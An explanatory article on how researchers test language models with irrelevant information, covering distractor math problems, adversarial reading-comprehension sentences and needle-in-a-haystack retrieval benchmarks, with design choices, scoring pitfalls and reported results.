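# Testing what language models attend to by adding irrelevant information

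## What a distractor test is and what it can show

A distractor test is an experiment on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tester takes a task the model can do, adds information that should not change the correct answer, and measures whether the model's answer changes.

> Clean version: Claire turns 20 in two years. Jessica is six years older than Claire. How old is Jessica now?
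>
> Distracted version: Claire turns 20 in two years. Jessica is six years older than Claire. Twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. How old is Jessica now?

Claire is 18 now, so Jessica is 24, with or without the extra sentence. The problem never gives the father's age, so the sentence about him doesn't help find Jessica's. Both versions are lightly reworded from GSM-IC, a set of school math problems with irrelevant facts added, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*.

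A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before giving the answer 24, a model may write out the steps (Claire is 18, add six), which researchers call its chain of thought. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and anything in the window can influence the tokens that come after it. Nearly every sentence in a school problem matters. The practical reason for running distractor tests is that in ordinary use the window also fills up with search results, old messages and tool output, much of which is irrelevant to the question.

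The added sentence is the distractor. A random distractor, such as a paragraph about glaciers in Jessica's problem, has nothing to do with the question's topic. A hard negative resembles the needed information or suggests a wrong answer. The sentence about the father is closer to a hard negative, because it mentions Jessica, is about ages and includes a number that could be used in the calculation.

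The kind of distractor the tester picks can matter more than anything else in the design. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on eleven sets of tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 77.8 on the clean versions, 70.8 with a random document added and 48.0 with a hard negative. Its score therefore fell by 7.0 points with the random document and 29.8 with the hard negative. The paper reports these drops as percentages of the clean score (9.0% and 38.3%), so readers need to convert them before comparing them with drops reported in points elsewhere. The drop also varied widely between tasks. Hard negatives lowered the model's score by 4.5 points on competition mathematics and by 51 points on questions that require combining several retrieved documents.

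### Origins in psychology and reading comprehension

Psychologists ran this experiment on people first. In *The disturbing effect of irrelevant information on Arithmetic Problem Solving*, Marzocchi, Cornoldi and colleagues (2002) gave twelve word problems to 20 children whose teachers rated them inattentive and to 20 other children with similar IQ and schooling. Four of the problems contained only the necessary facts, and the two groups did equally well on those. The other eight included irrelevant facts, and on these the inattentive children chose the right procedure less often than the others, regardless of where in the problem the irrelevant facts appeared. If all twelve problems had included irrelevant facts, the result might only have meant that the inattentive children were worse at arithmetic.

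Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999), in *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information*, found that fourth-graders who were poor at word problems remembered more of the irrelevant information than good solvers did, even though they could tell which facts were relevant. At least in children, recognizing that a fact is irrelevant and ignoring it while solving the problem seem to be separate abilities.

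Irrelevant information does not always mislead people either. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested 444 Dutch pupils on pairs of problems, such as one about a cycling race with and without the remark that the contestants came from 10 countries. On one-step problems, the surplus number had no significant effect on accuracy, which was 48.8% without it and 45.0% with it. Dutch lessons rely heavily on realistic stories, which may have prepared the pupils for surplus information.

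Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, brought the method to language software. They used SQuAD, a collection of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a stretch of text from the paragraph. To build a distractor, they took a question and replaced names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. They then invented a fake answer of the right type and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. Crowdworkers fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that actually answered the original question. For example, when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly answered John Elway, but it switched to Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph.

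Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This drop somewhat overstates the effect of a typical distractor, because the procedure tried up to five sentences per question and kept the most damaging. With one sentence picked at random, the systems averaged about 47. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 in the random-sentence version, which shows that the added sentences did not make the questions much harder for a competent reader. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of one system's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for an answer.

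### Why a changed answer counts as evidence

Suppose a model answers 24 to the clean problem. It may have worked out the sum, or it may have reproduced an answer it met in training, and that one run can't show which. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves that for any steps and answer a tester observes, one can construct two systems that produce both but respond differently when the evidence is edited. A grader who sees only the original run must give the two systems the same mark. To find out what an answer depends on, the tester has to change the input and see how the response changes.

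There are two useful ways to change it. An edit that leaves the correct answer alone should leave the model's answer alone as well, which Zhang and Li call invariance and write as

$$I = \Pr[a(T_0E) = a(E)],$$

where $a(E)$ is the answer on the original evidence $E$ and $T_0E$ is the evidence after a harmless edit. An edit that changes the correct answer should move the model's answer with it, which they call responsiveness. If Claire turns 30 in two years instead of 20, the model should say 34. A distractor test uses the harmless kind of edit. When the answer changes systematically, the added text has influenced it, and the model shows reliance on text that it had no reason to use.

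The word "systematically" matters because models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on two runs. Zhang and Li therefore compare $I$ with the agreement between two runs on unedited data. If two unedited runs agree on 92% of items, then 92% agreement between an unedited run and a distracted run is no evidence of distraction.

An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence than a changed one, because it does not show that the model ignored the added text. The answer may not depend on any of the text. A model that has memorized "24" for the Jessica problem passes the distractor test, but it would still answer 24 if Claire were turning 30. This happens in practice. Zhang and Li gave agents (models that work in steps and use tools) 18 questions about biological datasets. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models got 95% right with the data and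 83% right without it. They did all three of these things only 41% of the time: answer correctly, react when the evidence disappeared, and follow the evidence when the experimenters reversed it. One agent's working reflected the edit, but its answer did not change. It wrote that the gene it needed was missing from the dataset, then named that gene as its answer.

Irrelevant text can also affect a model without changing its answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the logit of the right answer, the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability, in small open-weight models. Putting "Computers are useful" in front of "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. This cuts Berlin's odds against any token whose logit is unchanged to about a third of what they were, but Berlin may still be the most likely answer by a wide margin.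 A test that records only final answers would then show no effect. "The capital of France is Paris", which is just as useless for finding Germany's capital, raised Berlin's logit by 1.8. Because irrelevant text can help as well as harm, a tester who looks only for harm will misread some of the results.

### Two meanings of "attend"

Saying that a distracted model "attended to" the wrong sentence can be confusing, because attention also has a technical meaning. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention weights, numbers that set how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. A tester with access to the model can read these weights directly. Reliance is the causal effect of a piece of input on the answer, and measuring it takes an experiment.

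A high attention weight does not guarantee an effect on behaviour. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a command-line tool that always failed, and inserted a message once the model was stuck in a loop of retries. With no message, the model gave up on 8% of 50 tasks. A reassuring message in the first person raised that to 36%. The same words in scrambled order left it at 8%, although the scrambled message received a higher average attention weight (0.55, against 0.43 for the readable one). This is one clear counterexample, but the weights come from a single layer of one small model, so it should not be relied on for broader conclusions.

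Attention to a distractor and reliance on it sometimes go together. Lee and colleagues found more attention on the distractor in runs that ended in a wrong answer. That is a correlation, and researchers dispute how far attention weights explain an answer. A distractor test measures reliance, which is all an outside tester can measure for most of the models people use, because their weights are not public.

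### Four claims that people draw from a drop

Say a model solves 95% of clean problems like Jessica's and 80% of the distracted ones. People draw at least four different conclusions from a result of this kind:

1. This model fails on these items when the distractor is there.
2. It fails because it follows a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on familiar data without the reasoning the task is meant to require. "Use every number in the problem" would be one.
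3. It will fail in the same way in real use, for instance on an invoice with a surplus figure in it.
4. Other models will fail too, including newer ones.

Only the claim about these items follows more or less directly from the score. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the general point as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ on a set of models $F$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. They advise writing down the inference, listing the assumptions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the inference to what the remaining assumptions support. The claim about real use can be supported without first establishing the claim about shortcuts, because a model can fail on real invoices for a reason nobody has identified.

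To support the claim about these items, the tester needs distractors that are irrelevant, clean versions of the same items, and repeat runs to rule out chance. Extending the claim to other items of the same sort takes a little more, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions: the test items were not used to train the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Independence is often doubtful in distractor tests, since a thousand problems generated from ten templates may be closer to ten independent items than to a thousand.

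To show that a model relies on a shortcut, a tester has to examine its errors. If the model answers 32 to Jessica's problem, it has given the father's present age, probably because of the distractor. If it answers 26, it has failed to subtract the two years, a mistake it could also have made on the clean version. Jia and Liang did this analysis on their four main systems and found that in 96.6% of the failures the system had taken its answer from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of human failures. For one system, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly with the distractor shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong, which suggests that it relied on matching words. The most telling result came from retraining a system on examples with distractors. Its score on the original distractors rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored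 only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the front of the paragraph and changed the set of fake answers. The system had apparently learned new shortcuts, skipping the last sentence and rejecting the usual fake answers, which a test using only the original distractors would have missed.

Even a clear pattern of errors can have other explanations. One is contextual entrainment, an effect discussed in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), in which tokens that appear early in a prompt become more likely in the output even when they are random. This could put an irrelevant number into an answer even if the model follows no rule about using numbers. The model may also be following a convention that usually holds. Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015), in *Word problems*, describe a study in which 97 first- and second-graders were told that a ship carries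 26 sheep and 10 goats and were asked the captain's age. Seventy-six of them calculated an age. Textbooks teach children that every problem has a solution and that every number counts, and a model trained on textbook problems may well learn the same. Whether to call that a failure of reasoning is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A tester can at least probe this question by telling the model that some of the facts may be irrelevant and measuring how much of the drop in accuracy remains.

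The claim about real use needs evidence from outside the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes predictive validity as the question of whether a score predicts performance in deployment. Establishing it would require measuring the drop in score for a range of models, counting their errors on real documents, and checking whether models with larger drops make more errors. More realistic distractors would also help. Articles about the Super Bowl don't mention a Champ Bowl, and ordinary writing doesn't involve picking the most damaging of five sentences. Such a test can still be useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that sensitivity to a meaningful intervention can be informative even when a benchmark is a poor label for a broad capability.

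The most direct way to learn whether a result holds for other models is to test them. Jia and Liang developed their distractors on four systems and then tried twelve more, whose scores all fell, so the result carried over well within one generation of models. How well it carries over depends on how the distractors were made. Sentences chosen to hurt one system hurt the others nearly as much, but gibberish tuned word by word against one system lowered its F1 to 4.8 and left another's at 58.4. A higher score on the clean versions does not reliably predict a smaller drop. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the clean versions, 77.8 to 72.0, but lost 29.8 points to hard negatives, while gpt-oss-120b lost 21.8. If the original distractors were tuned against an older model, the tester should build new ones for the new model before concluding that the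 problem has gone away.

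## Building retrieval tests: finding a planted fact in long text

A retrieval test hides one fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model for it, so nearly the whole prompt is distractor text. Kamradt (2023), in *Needle In A Haystack*, published code that places a random statement in a long context, asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this for many text lengths and needle positions. Kamradt ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 8 November 2023 and on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on 21 November, and developers soon adopted it as a standard check on long context windows. Most later retrieval tests keep the procedure and change one or two design choices.

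### The choices, in order

The needle and question in this prompt come from *NoLiMa* by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025).

> [about 8,000 tokens of book extracts] Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. [about 24,000 more tokens of book extracts]
>
> Which character has been to Dresden?

The Semper Opera House is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki. To get to this prompt, a tester has to make seven choices.

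1. The needle. It should state something the model can't know from training, because otherwise the model may answer without reading the text. An invented resident of Dresden works and the city's population doesn't. Modarressi and colleagues draw the name at random from a varied pool and leave out any name that already occurs in the haystack.

2. The haystack. Kamradt's test used essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Whatever the text, it must not contain a second answer, and a novel in which somebody travels to Dresden would spoil this item. Modarressi and colleagues had a language model read their haystacks in pieces of 1,000 characters and flag possible answers to each question. One of them checked the flagged passages by hand, and they repeated the process until there was nothing left to remove. They also stitched each haystack together from short snippets of ten books, in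 case a model had memorized a whole book.

3. The length, here about 32,000 tokens. The set of lengths should include some very short ones, which serve as the clean version. To make a shorter haystack, it is safest to cut the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, summarized theirs instead (Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, about two million tokens), which changes how dense the prose is as well as how long it is.

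4. The depth, meaning the needle's position as a percentage of the text, here 25%. A widely available version of the test, Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, by default combines 15 lengths from 10,000 to 120,000 tokens with 15 depths, which makes 225 prompts per pass. The code inserts the needle between two sentences, so that it never cuts one in half.

5. The distractors. The prompt above has none beyond the haystack itself. A tester could add a sentence that mentions Dresden without placing anyone there, or a rival needle such as "Mara lives next to the Sydney Opera House". These should replace some of the filler, since otherwise the distracted version is also longer.

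6. The question. "Who lives next to the Semper Opera House?" repeats the needle's words. Asking about Dresden takes one step of general knowledge, and asking about Saxony, the state Dresden is in, takes two. The instructions around the question matter too. At its limit of 272,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini retrieved 89% of explicitly stated facts for Ebrahimzadeh and Salili under an ordinary prompt. When they added an instruction to admit not knowing if the answer was missing from the text, this fell to 72%, because the model began to decline questions that the text did answer. A tester who adds such a line for safety will count those refusals as retrieval failures.

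7. The scoring rule. Here any response that contains "Yuki" is correct. Such string matching is cheap and works well for a single unusual name, though a response that listed every character in the text would also pass.

String matching does badly when the answer has several correct forms. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found that 36 of 200 responses on one set of questions were right but failed the match, for instance because the model wrote "3" where the key had "three". They switched to a language model as judge and found 17 errors of this kind in 400 responses they checked by hand.

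Judges make their own mistakes, however. Inspect Evals grades answers from 1 to 10 against a reference, and one of its needles is about the first band to play on the Moon. The grader, a Mistral model, gave low marks to the correct answer, "the Virtual Rocket Band", with the explanation that no band has ever played on the Moon. For most needle positions, it labelled 10% to 20% of answers "unrelated". Some of those answers may have been wrong, but the example shows why a tester should tell the judge to use only the reference answer, and should read a sample of its grades before trusting a heat map of scores.

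### Why the plain test became too easy

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) reported that GPT-4.1 and its two smaller variants found the planted fact at every position in texts of up to a million tokens. A test that even the smallest model passes perfectly can still catch a broken system, but it provides little information about how models handle distractors.

Finding the needle is easy partly because the question usually repeats the needle's words. Modarressi and colleagues found that 90.5% of the question's words also appear in the needle in Kamradt's original test, compared with 6.9% in their own. Transformers are very good at finding repeated strings, so a model can locate the needle by matching words, without working out which sentence answers the question.

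The needle also tends to look out of place. In the runs that Inspect Evals describes, Mistral's medium-sized model sometimes gave the right answer about the Moon and then added that the sentence was a non-sequitur, or that the answer was a joke. A sentence about a band on the Moon stands out in an essay about startups, whatever the question is. Both cues are shortcuts in the sense of the previous section, and neither is reliably present when someone searches a contract for a clause.

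Some differences between models reappear when the needle fits its surroundings. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili planted invented facts about Balzac's characters that suited the story, and tested four of the cheaper models of 2025 at their full context lengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash (a million tokens) and DeepSeek V3.2 (128,000) retrieved 99% of the explicit facts, GPT-5 mini retrieved 89%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved 68% at about 175,000 tokens. The study has no matching condition with an out-of-place needle, so we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty comes from the needle blending in.

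### Rival needles

The most direct fix is to plant several needles that look alike. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this in its multi-key task. One needle reads "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", another gives 54321 as the number for "large-model", and the question asks for the "long-context" number. A model can no longer answer just by noticing an odd sentence, because all the needles are equally odd. In the hardest setting, the haystack consists entirely of distractor needles.

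Hsieh and colleagues closely examined Yi-34B, an open-weight model that was almost perfect at finding a single needle in ordinary essays. Its accuracy fell steadily as they added rival needles, and it was about 40 points lower at 256,000 tokens when the haystack consisted only of rivals. Yi-34B's developers claimed a window of only 200,000 tokens, so the drop within that window was probably smaller. When the model was wrong, it often returned the value from a needle close to the right one, which suggests that it had found roughly the right region but not the exact key. Testers can see this pattern only if they record which rival each wrong answer came from.

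These scores are out of date, and even at the time the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had little trouble. It averaged 96.7 across the benchmark's thirteen tasks at 4,000 tokens and 94.4 at 128,000. The multi-key question also contains the exact key, so the task measures whether a model can pick out one exact match among many near matches. It is weak evidence of whether a model can find text that is worded differently from the question.

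### Removing the shared words

*NoLiMa* removes the words shared by the question and the needle, as in the question about Dresden. Modarressi and colleagues wrote 58 pairs of needle and question and put each at 26 depths in five haystacks, for a total of 7,540 prompts at every length. They tested twelve models, all from 2024. At 32,000 tokens, ten of them scored at most half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o did best, falling from 99.3% to 69.7%. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, fell from 97.3% to 42.7%.

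The short-text score shows that the models had learned where the Semper Opera House is and could make the inference. For each pair, Modarressi and colleagues used the best of the results at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. The best of three noisy measurements is too high on average, so this score is slightly inflated and the drop from it is somewhat too large. A tester who copies the design could average the three results instead.

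The study is convincing because it also restored the words shared between question and needle. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B answered 98.5% of questions that named the landmark in the needle, 56.2% of those that needed one step of association and 25.9% of those that needed two. The kind of needle and the length were the same, so length alone can't explain the gap. When the harder questions came with four names to choose from, one of them correct, accuracy rose to 93.1% for one step and 87.2% for two. Guessing among four names would have raised the scores only to about 67% and 44%, so most of the gain must come from having a name to look for.

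Shared words can also lower the model's score. When the haystack contained an irrelevant sentence with the question's keyword, such as "Dresden", GPT-4o's short-text score fell to 93.8%, and the longest text at which it kept 85% of its short-text score fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. Such a sentence is a much purer hard negative than a rival needle, because it offers no competing answer in the right format and shares only a word with the question, one that the true needle lacks. This can easily happen in document search, when the passage with the answer uses different words from the query and several useless passages use the same ones.

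Items were harder when the needle put the landmark before the name ("the Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives"). Modarressi and colleagues think this is because a transformer position can draw only on earlier text, so the words "Semper Opera House" can't yet carry any information about Yuki. They didn't test that explanation, but a tester should still use both orders, or at least avoid mixing them unevenly. Letting the model write out its reasoning steps helped less than one might expect. On the ten hardest pairs, the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. A question with a single clue has little to break into steps, and the model has to find the sentence before it can reason about it.

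### Haystacks made of the same material as the needle

In all of these designs except the one filled with rivals, most of the haystack is ordinary prose that a model could learn to skip. Replacing that prose with thousands of sentences that closely resemble the needle means some will change the answer by accident. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2025) solves this problem with a theorem prover, a program that checks automatically whether a statement follows logically from others.

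A small test item has three numbered lines. L0 states that everyone who is happy is rich, L1 that Mary is happy, and L2 that Nina is rich. The model receives the hypothesis "Mary is not rich" and must name the lines that together contradict it, which are L0 and L1. L2 is the distractor, and it shares the word "rich" with the hypothesis.

To build large items, Sileo starts with sets of 32 generated sentences, each paired with a logical formula, and merges the sets two at a time. After each merge, a prover checks for contradictions, and the program deletes sentences responsible for them one at a time until the combined set is consistent. Each round doubles the maximum size, up to 4,096 sentences. The program then looks for a hypothesis that the set contradicts, and removes each supporting sentence in turn. If the contradiction survives a removal, the remaining sentences are enough to produce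 it, and the program discards the item. In the items that remain, every supporting sentence is necessary, so there is exactly one correct answer, and the other sentences, called distractors, provably don't affect it. The program then randomly deletes distractors to make versions of the same item with 8 to 2,048 sentences. The generation took twelve days on a 52-thread server.

The model's answer earns partial credit equal to the number of lines it shares with the key, divided by the number of distinct lines in the two combined. In the small example, answering L0 and L2 would earn one third.

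The test used small and mid-sized models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, plus Meta's Llama 3 family. All were nearly perfect on the ordinary needle test up to at least 32,000 tokens, but on this test they were already failing at 128 sentences, or about 1,600 tokens. When they had to find two supporting lines among 1,024 sentences, none scored above 20%.

This is partly because the models were bad at logic. To separate that weakness from the effect of the filler, Sileo also ran the items with sentences from Paul Graham's essays in place of the generated distractors. When the model had to find one supporting line, scores were much higher with the essays. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also clearly better than the other models on the generated distractors, an advantage that the essay version alone would not have shown. When the hypothesis was also in the text and the model had to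 find lines that contradicted each other, the task was hard with either filler, so a low score in that variant mostly reflects the difficulty of the task.

The guarantee makes the test less realistic, because the sentences come from a grammar and nobody in practice has to search 2,048 statements about who is happy and who is rich. Still, this is the only design here in which irrelevance is proved for each item rather than judged by a reader.

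### Distractors from real search systems

Many applications fill the context window by running a search and pasting in the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The distractors are then the irrelevant results that the search engine ranked highly. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this situation in a test called HaystackCraft. The test puts the Wikipedia articles needed to answer a question into the prompt, then fills the remaining space with the highest-ranked other articles from a search of all 6.95 million English Wikipedia articles. Each question needs between one and four articles.

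The tests compare three search methods: one that ranks articles by shared words, one that compares numerical representations of meaning, and a combination of the two. They can also rerank the results by following hyperlinks from the top articles, which favours pages that other relevant pages link to. The needed articles are always in the prompt, so a difference in the score must come from the distractors or the order of the documents, rather than from the search missing a needed article.

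Across 15 models, searching by meaning produced harder distractors than searching by words, presumably because it finds passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. Reranking by links improved the models' scores by up to 44%. A single robustness figure for a model is therefore not enough, since the figure depends on the search engine used. Search engines normally list the best results first, so the needle tends to sit near the top, and a better search engine moves it higher. Li and colleagues therefore test both the ranked order and a random one. They also test a version in which the model rewrites its own queries over several rounds, which belongs with the tests of agents.

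Gao and colleagues tested how performance changes as the proportion of hard negatives in a fixed-length prompt increases. The hard negatives were passages of 100 to 150 tokens that a word-based search had found for the question, and a language model had checked that none contained the answer. The filler around them was either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, with 128,000 tokens and the repetitive filler, the first tenth of the hard negatives caused 58% of the total drop in performance, compared with the 10% expected if each did equal damage. Most combinations of model, length and question set also showed a disproportionate drop from the first hard negatives, although a few didn't.

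Their explanation starts from the fact that attention weights sum to one, so passages compete for them. With a proportion $p$ of hard negatives among the distractors, the weight on the passage with the answer is

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c},$$

where $a$ is the combined pull of the distractors if all of them were weak, $b$ is their pull if all were hard negatives, and $c$ is the pull of everything else in the prompt, each relative to the needed passage. Suppose that $b$ is 55 times $a$ and that both are large. Going from no hard negatives to 10% then cuts the weight to about 16% of its starting value, and replacing all the remaining filler takes it down to about 2%. Most of the loss comes at the start. This is a model of attention, and the step from there to answers needs separate evidence.

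A prompt of 128,000 tokens holds roughly a thousand such passages, so the first 10% amounts to about a hundred hard negatives. The study doesn't show that a single bad search result ruins an answer. Its results do imply that testing only at proportions of 0, 25, 50 and 100% would miss how the drop develops, and that most of the measurements should lie below 10%. The ratio is unreliable when the total drop is small, because its denominator is then close to zero. For people who build search systems, the practical finding is that filtering out some of the hard negatives helped mainly by making the prompt shorter. Removing them brought a large recovery only when almost none were left.

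### Shorter needles are harder to use

In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the needle while keeping the distractors fixed at about 20,000 tokens. For a question about who played the Super Bowl halftime show in 2016, the small needle is the sentence with the answer, the medium one is the paragraph around it, and the large one also includes as many as eight neighbouring paragraphs. They did the same with biomedical questions and mathematics problems. Across seven models, accuracy was lower with small needles and depended more on the needle's position. Accuracy with small needles was highest when they were near the start of the context.

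The small needles held enough information to answer most of the questions. Given only the needle and no distractors, GPT-4o answered 98% of the biomedical questions with the small version and 100% with the large one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 86% of the general-knowledge questions with the small version and 80% with the large one. Bianchi and colleagues also ran the questions with no text at all and with only the distractors, to check whether a model could answer without the needle. These three checks take little extra work and suit any retrieval test.

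It is less clear that length itself matters. The large biomedical needle contains a database query, the rows it returned and the answer in words, so the key facts appear several times. A longer passage is also more likely to share words with the question. Length, repetition and overlap increase together in this design. To isolate the effect of length, a tester could pad a small needle with neutral sentences from the same document. Whatever the cause, two tests with needles of different sizes are not comparable, even if everything else matches.

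### Reproducing the n-th reply, and walking a graph

Two tests that developers often quote for new models differ more from Kamradt's procedure. One is MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), which comes from Google's work on its Gemini models. OpenAI released an open version in April 2025. The haystack is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs or a blog post about rocks. Two, four or eight of the requests are identical. At the end, the user might ask for the third poem about tapirs, and the model must reproduce that reply word for word.

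The model has to find one of several poems about tapirs by its place in the sequence, because the others fit the description equally well. OpenAI explains that the text also includes stories about tapirs and poems about frogs, which match only part of the description. Word matching can narrow the search to a few candidates, but it can't identify the right one.

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) gives a response a score of zero unless it begins with a required random string, such as "aYooSG8CQg". If the string is present, a standard Python function compares the response with the right text and returns a similarity between 0 and 1, calculated as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two texts. The average score is therefore not the percentage of questions answered correctly. A model that reproduces the wrong poem perfectly still gets some credit,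 because any two poems about tapirs share some character sequences, while a model that finds the right poem but omits the string gets none. To measure distraction specifically, it would help to also count how often the response best matches the answer to one of the other identical requests.

A few lines of code could solve every MRCR item, yet the highest score Mai and Attia recorded in September 2025 was 0.256, on conversations of up to about 128,000 words. They warn that several versions of both MRCR and the plain needle test are in use. Google reported Gemini results on an internal version that outsiders couldn't use, and Meta didn't say which needle test it had run on Llama 4. An MRCR score means little without the version, the number of identical requests and the conversation length.

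In GraphWalks, which OpenAI released at the same time, the prompt is a list of connections between nodes with meaningless hexadecimal names. The model gets a starting node and must list all the nodes a given number of steps away. Suppose the list has a connection from b3 to f7 and, much later, one from a1 to b3. Starting from a1, the node two steps away is f7. A reader going through the list once would pass the first connection before knowing that b3 matters. By contrast, a reader could in principle solve an MRCR item in a single pass by counting poems.

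The distractors in GraphWalks are the connections that the search never uses, and they look exactly like the ones it does use. A tester can add more connections without changing the answer by starting them from nodes the search can't reach, then compare results on the same graph with and without them. However, a model may answer wrongly because it lost track of the search rather than because it overlooked a line in the prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 61.7% at its release, but that score alone doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

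### Choosing a design

The choice of test depends mostly on what the model will have to ignore in use. For a system that answers questions from a company's files, the most useful test is probably a HaystackCraft-style one built with the company's own search engine and documents, though this kind is the hardest to keep free of accidental answers. The artificial designs are better for finding which kind of similarity causes errors, because they let the tester change one thing at a time.

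| What the tester wants to know | Design | Worth checking before blaming the distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find a stated fact anywhere in its window? | One needle that fits the text, over a grid of lengths and depths | Grader errors and refusals |
| Can it pick the right record among similar ones? | Rival needles, as Hsieh and colleagues use them | Whether it copies the value correctly when there are no rivals |
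| Can it tell apart items that differ only in their order? | MRCR | Missing prefix strings |
| Can it find an answer worded differently from the question? | No shared words, after Modarressi and colleagues | Whether it makes the association in a short text |
| Do very similar but provably harmless sentences mislead it? | Generated logic, after Sileo | Whether it solves the same items among unrelated sentences |
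| Will the results of a particular search engine distract it? | Top-ranked wrong documents, after Li and colleagues | Whether a "wrong" document contains the answer |
| How clean do search results have to be? | A fixed length with a rising share of hard negatives, mostly below 10%, after Gao and colleagues | Whether the total drop is large enough to divide up |
| Can it follow links scattered through the prompt? | GraphWalks | Whether it can do the same search on a tiny graph |

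## Building arithmetic problems with irrelevant facts

An arithmetic problem with irrelevant facts tests whether a model can work out which facts to use. The problem is usually short, so the facts are easy to find, unlike in a retrieval test, where finding the needed sentence is the hard part. Testers can add an irrelevant sentence to an existing problem, as in the one about Jessica's age, or have a program generate the whole problem from a graph of quantities, including some that don't affect the answer.

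### Adding a sentence to an existing problem

For GSM-IC, Shi and colleagues started from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school math problems. They picked 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these take two steps and the rest take up to seven. Just before the question they inserted one sentence, made from a template, and varied three things:

- Topic. The sentence about Claire's father is on topic, because the problem is about ages. A sentence about the length of a road would be off topic.
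- Role name. The sentence can mention someone connected to a person in the problem ("Claire's father") or a stranger.
- Size of the number. A number is in range if it lies between a tenth of and ten times some number in the problem or its solution.

The combinations produced 58,052 problems. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences left the answers unchanged, then ran their tests on a random sample of 4,000, or about 40 versions of each original problem.

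They scored the results in two ways. Micro accuracy is the share of all distracted problems that the model gets right. Macro accuracy is the share of original problems for which the model gets every distracted version right. A model that solves 39 of 40 versions of Jessica's problem gets almost full credit for them in the micro score and none in the macro score.

These are the results, in percent, for code-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model. The last two columns show the effect of adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."

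| Prompting method | Clean | Micro | Macro | Micro, with instruction | Macro, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example with a chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 | 77.8 | 15.0 |
| One worked example split into subquestions ("least-to-most") | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 | 80.6 | 25.0 |
| One worked example written as a Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 | 56.7 | 6.0 |
| No worked example, only a request to think step by step | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 30.5 | 1.0 |

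The macro scores depend heavily on the number of versions of each problem, so low scores are less alarming than they look. A model that gets each version right 99% of the time, independently, would solve all 40 versions of only about 67% of the problems. Macro scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of versions. Within one test, they help show how failures are spread across problems. With least-to-most prompting, text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model from 2022, lost only 4.7 points on the micro score (81.0 to 76.3), but its macro score was 5% because its failures were spread thinly over nearly all the problems.

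The drops in accuracy are probably somewhat too large because of how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. A model that solved a problem partly by luck may fail when the problem is reworded, even without an irrelevant fact. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 95% of the chosen problems but only about 60% of a broader GSM8K sample. A tester who selects problems this way should measure accuracy without the irrelevant facts on a fresh run, preferably with slightly changed wording.

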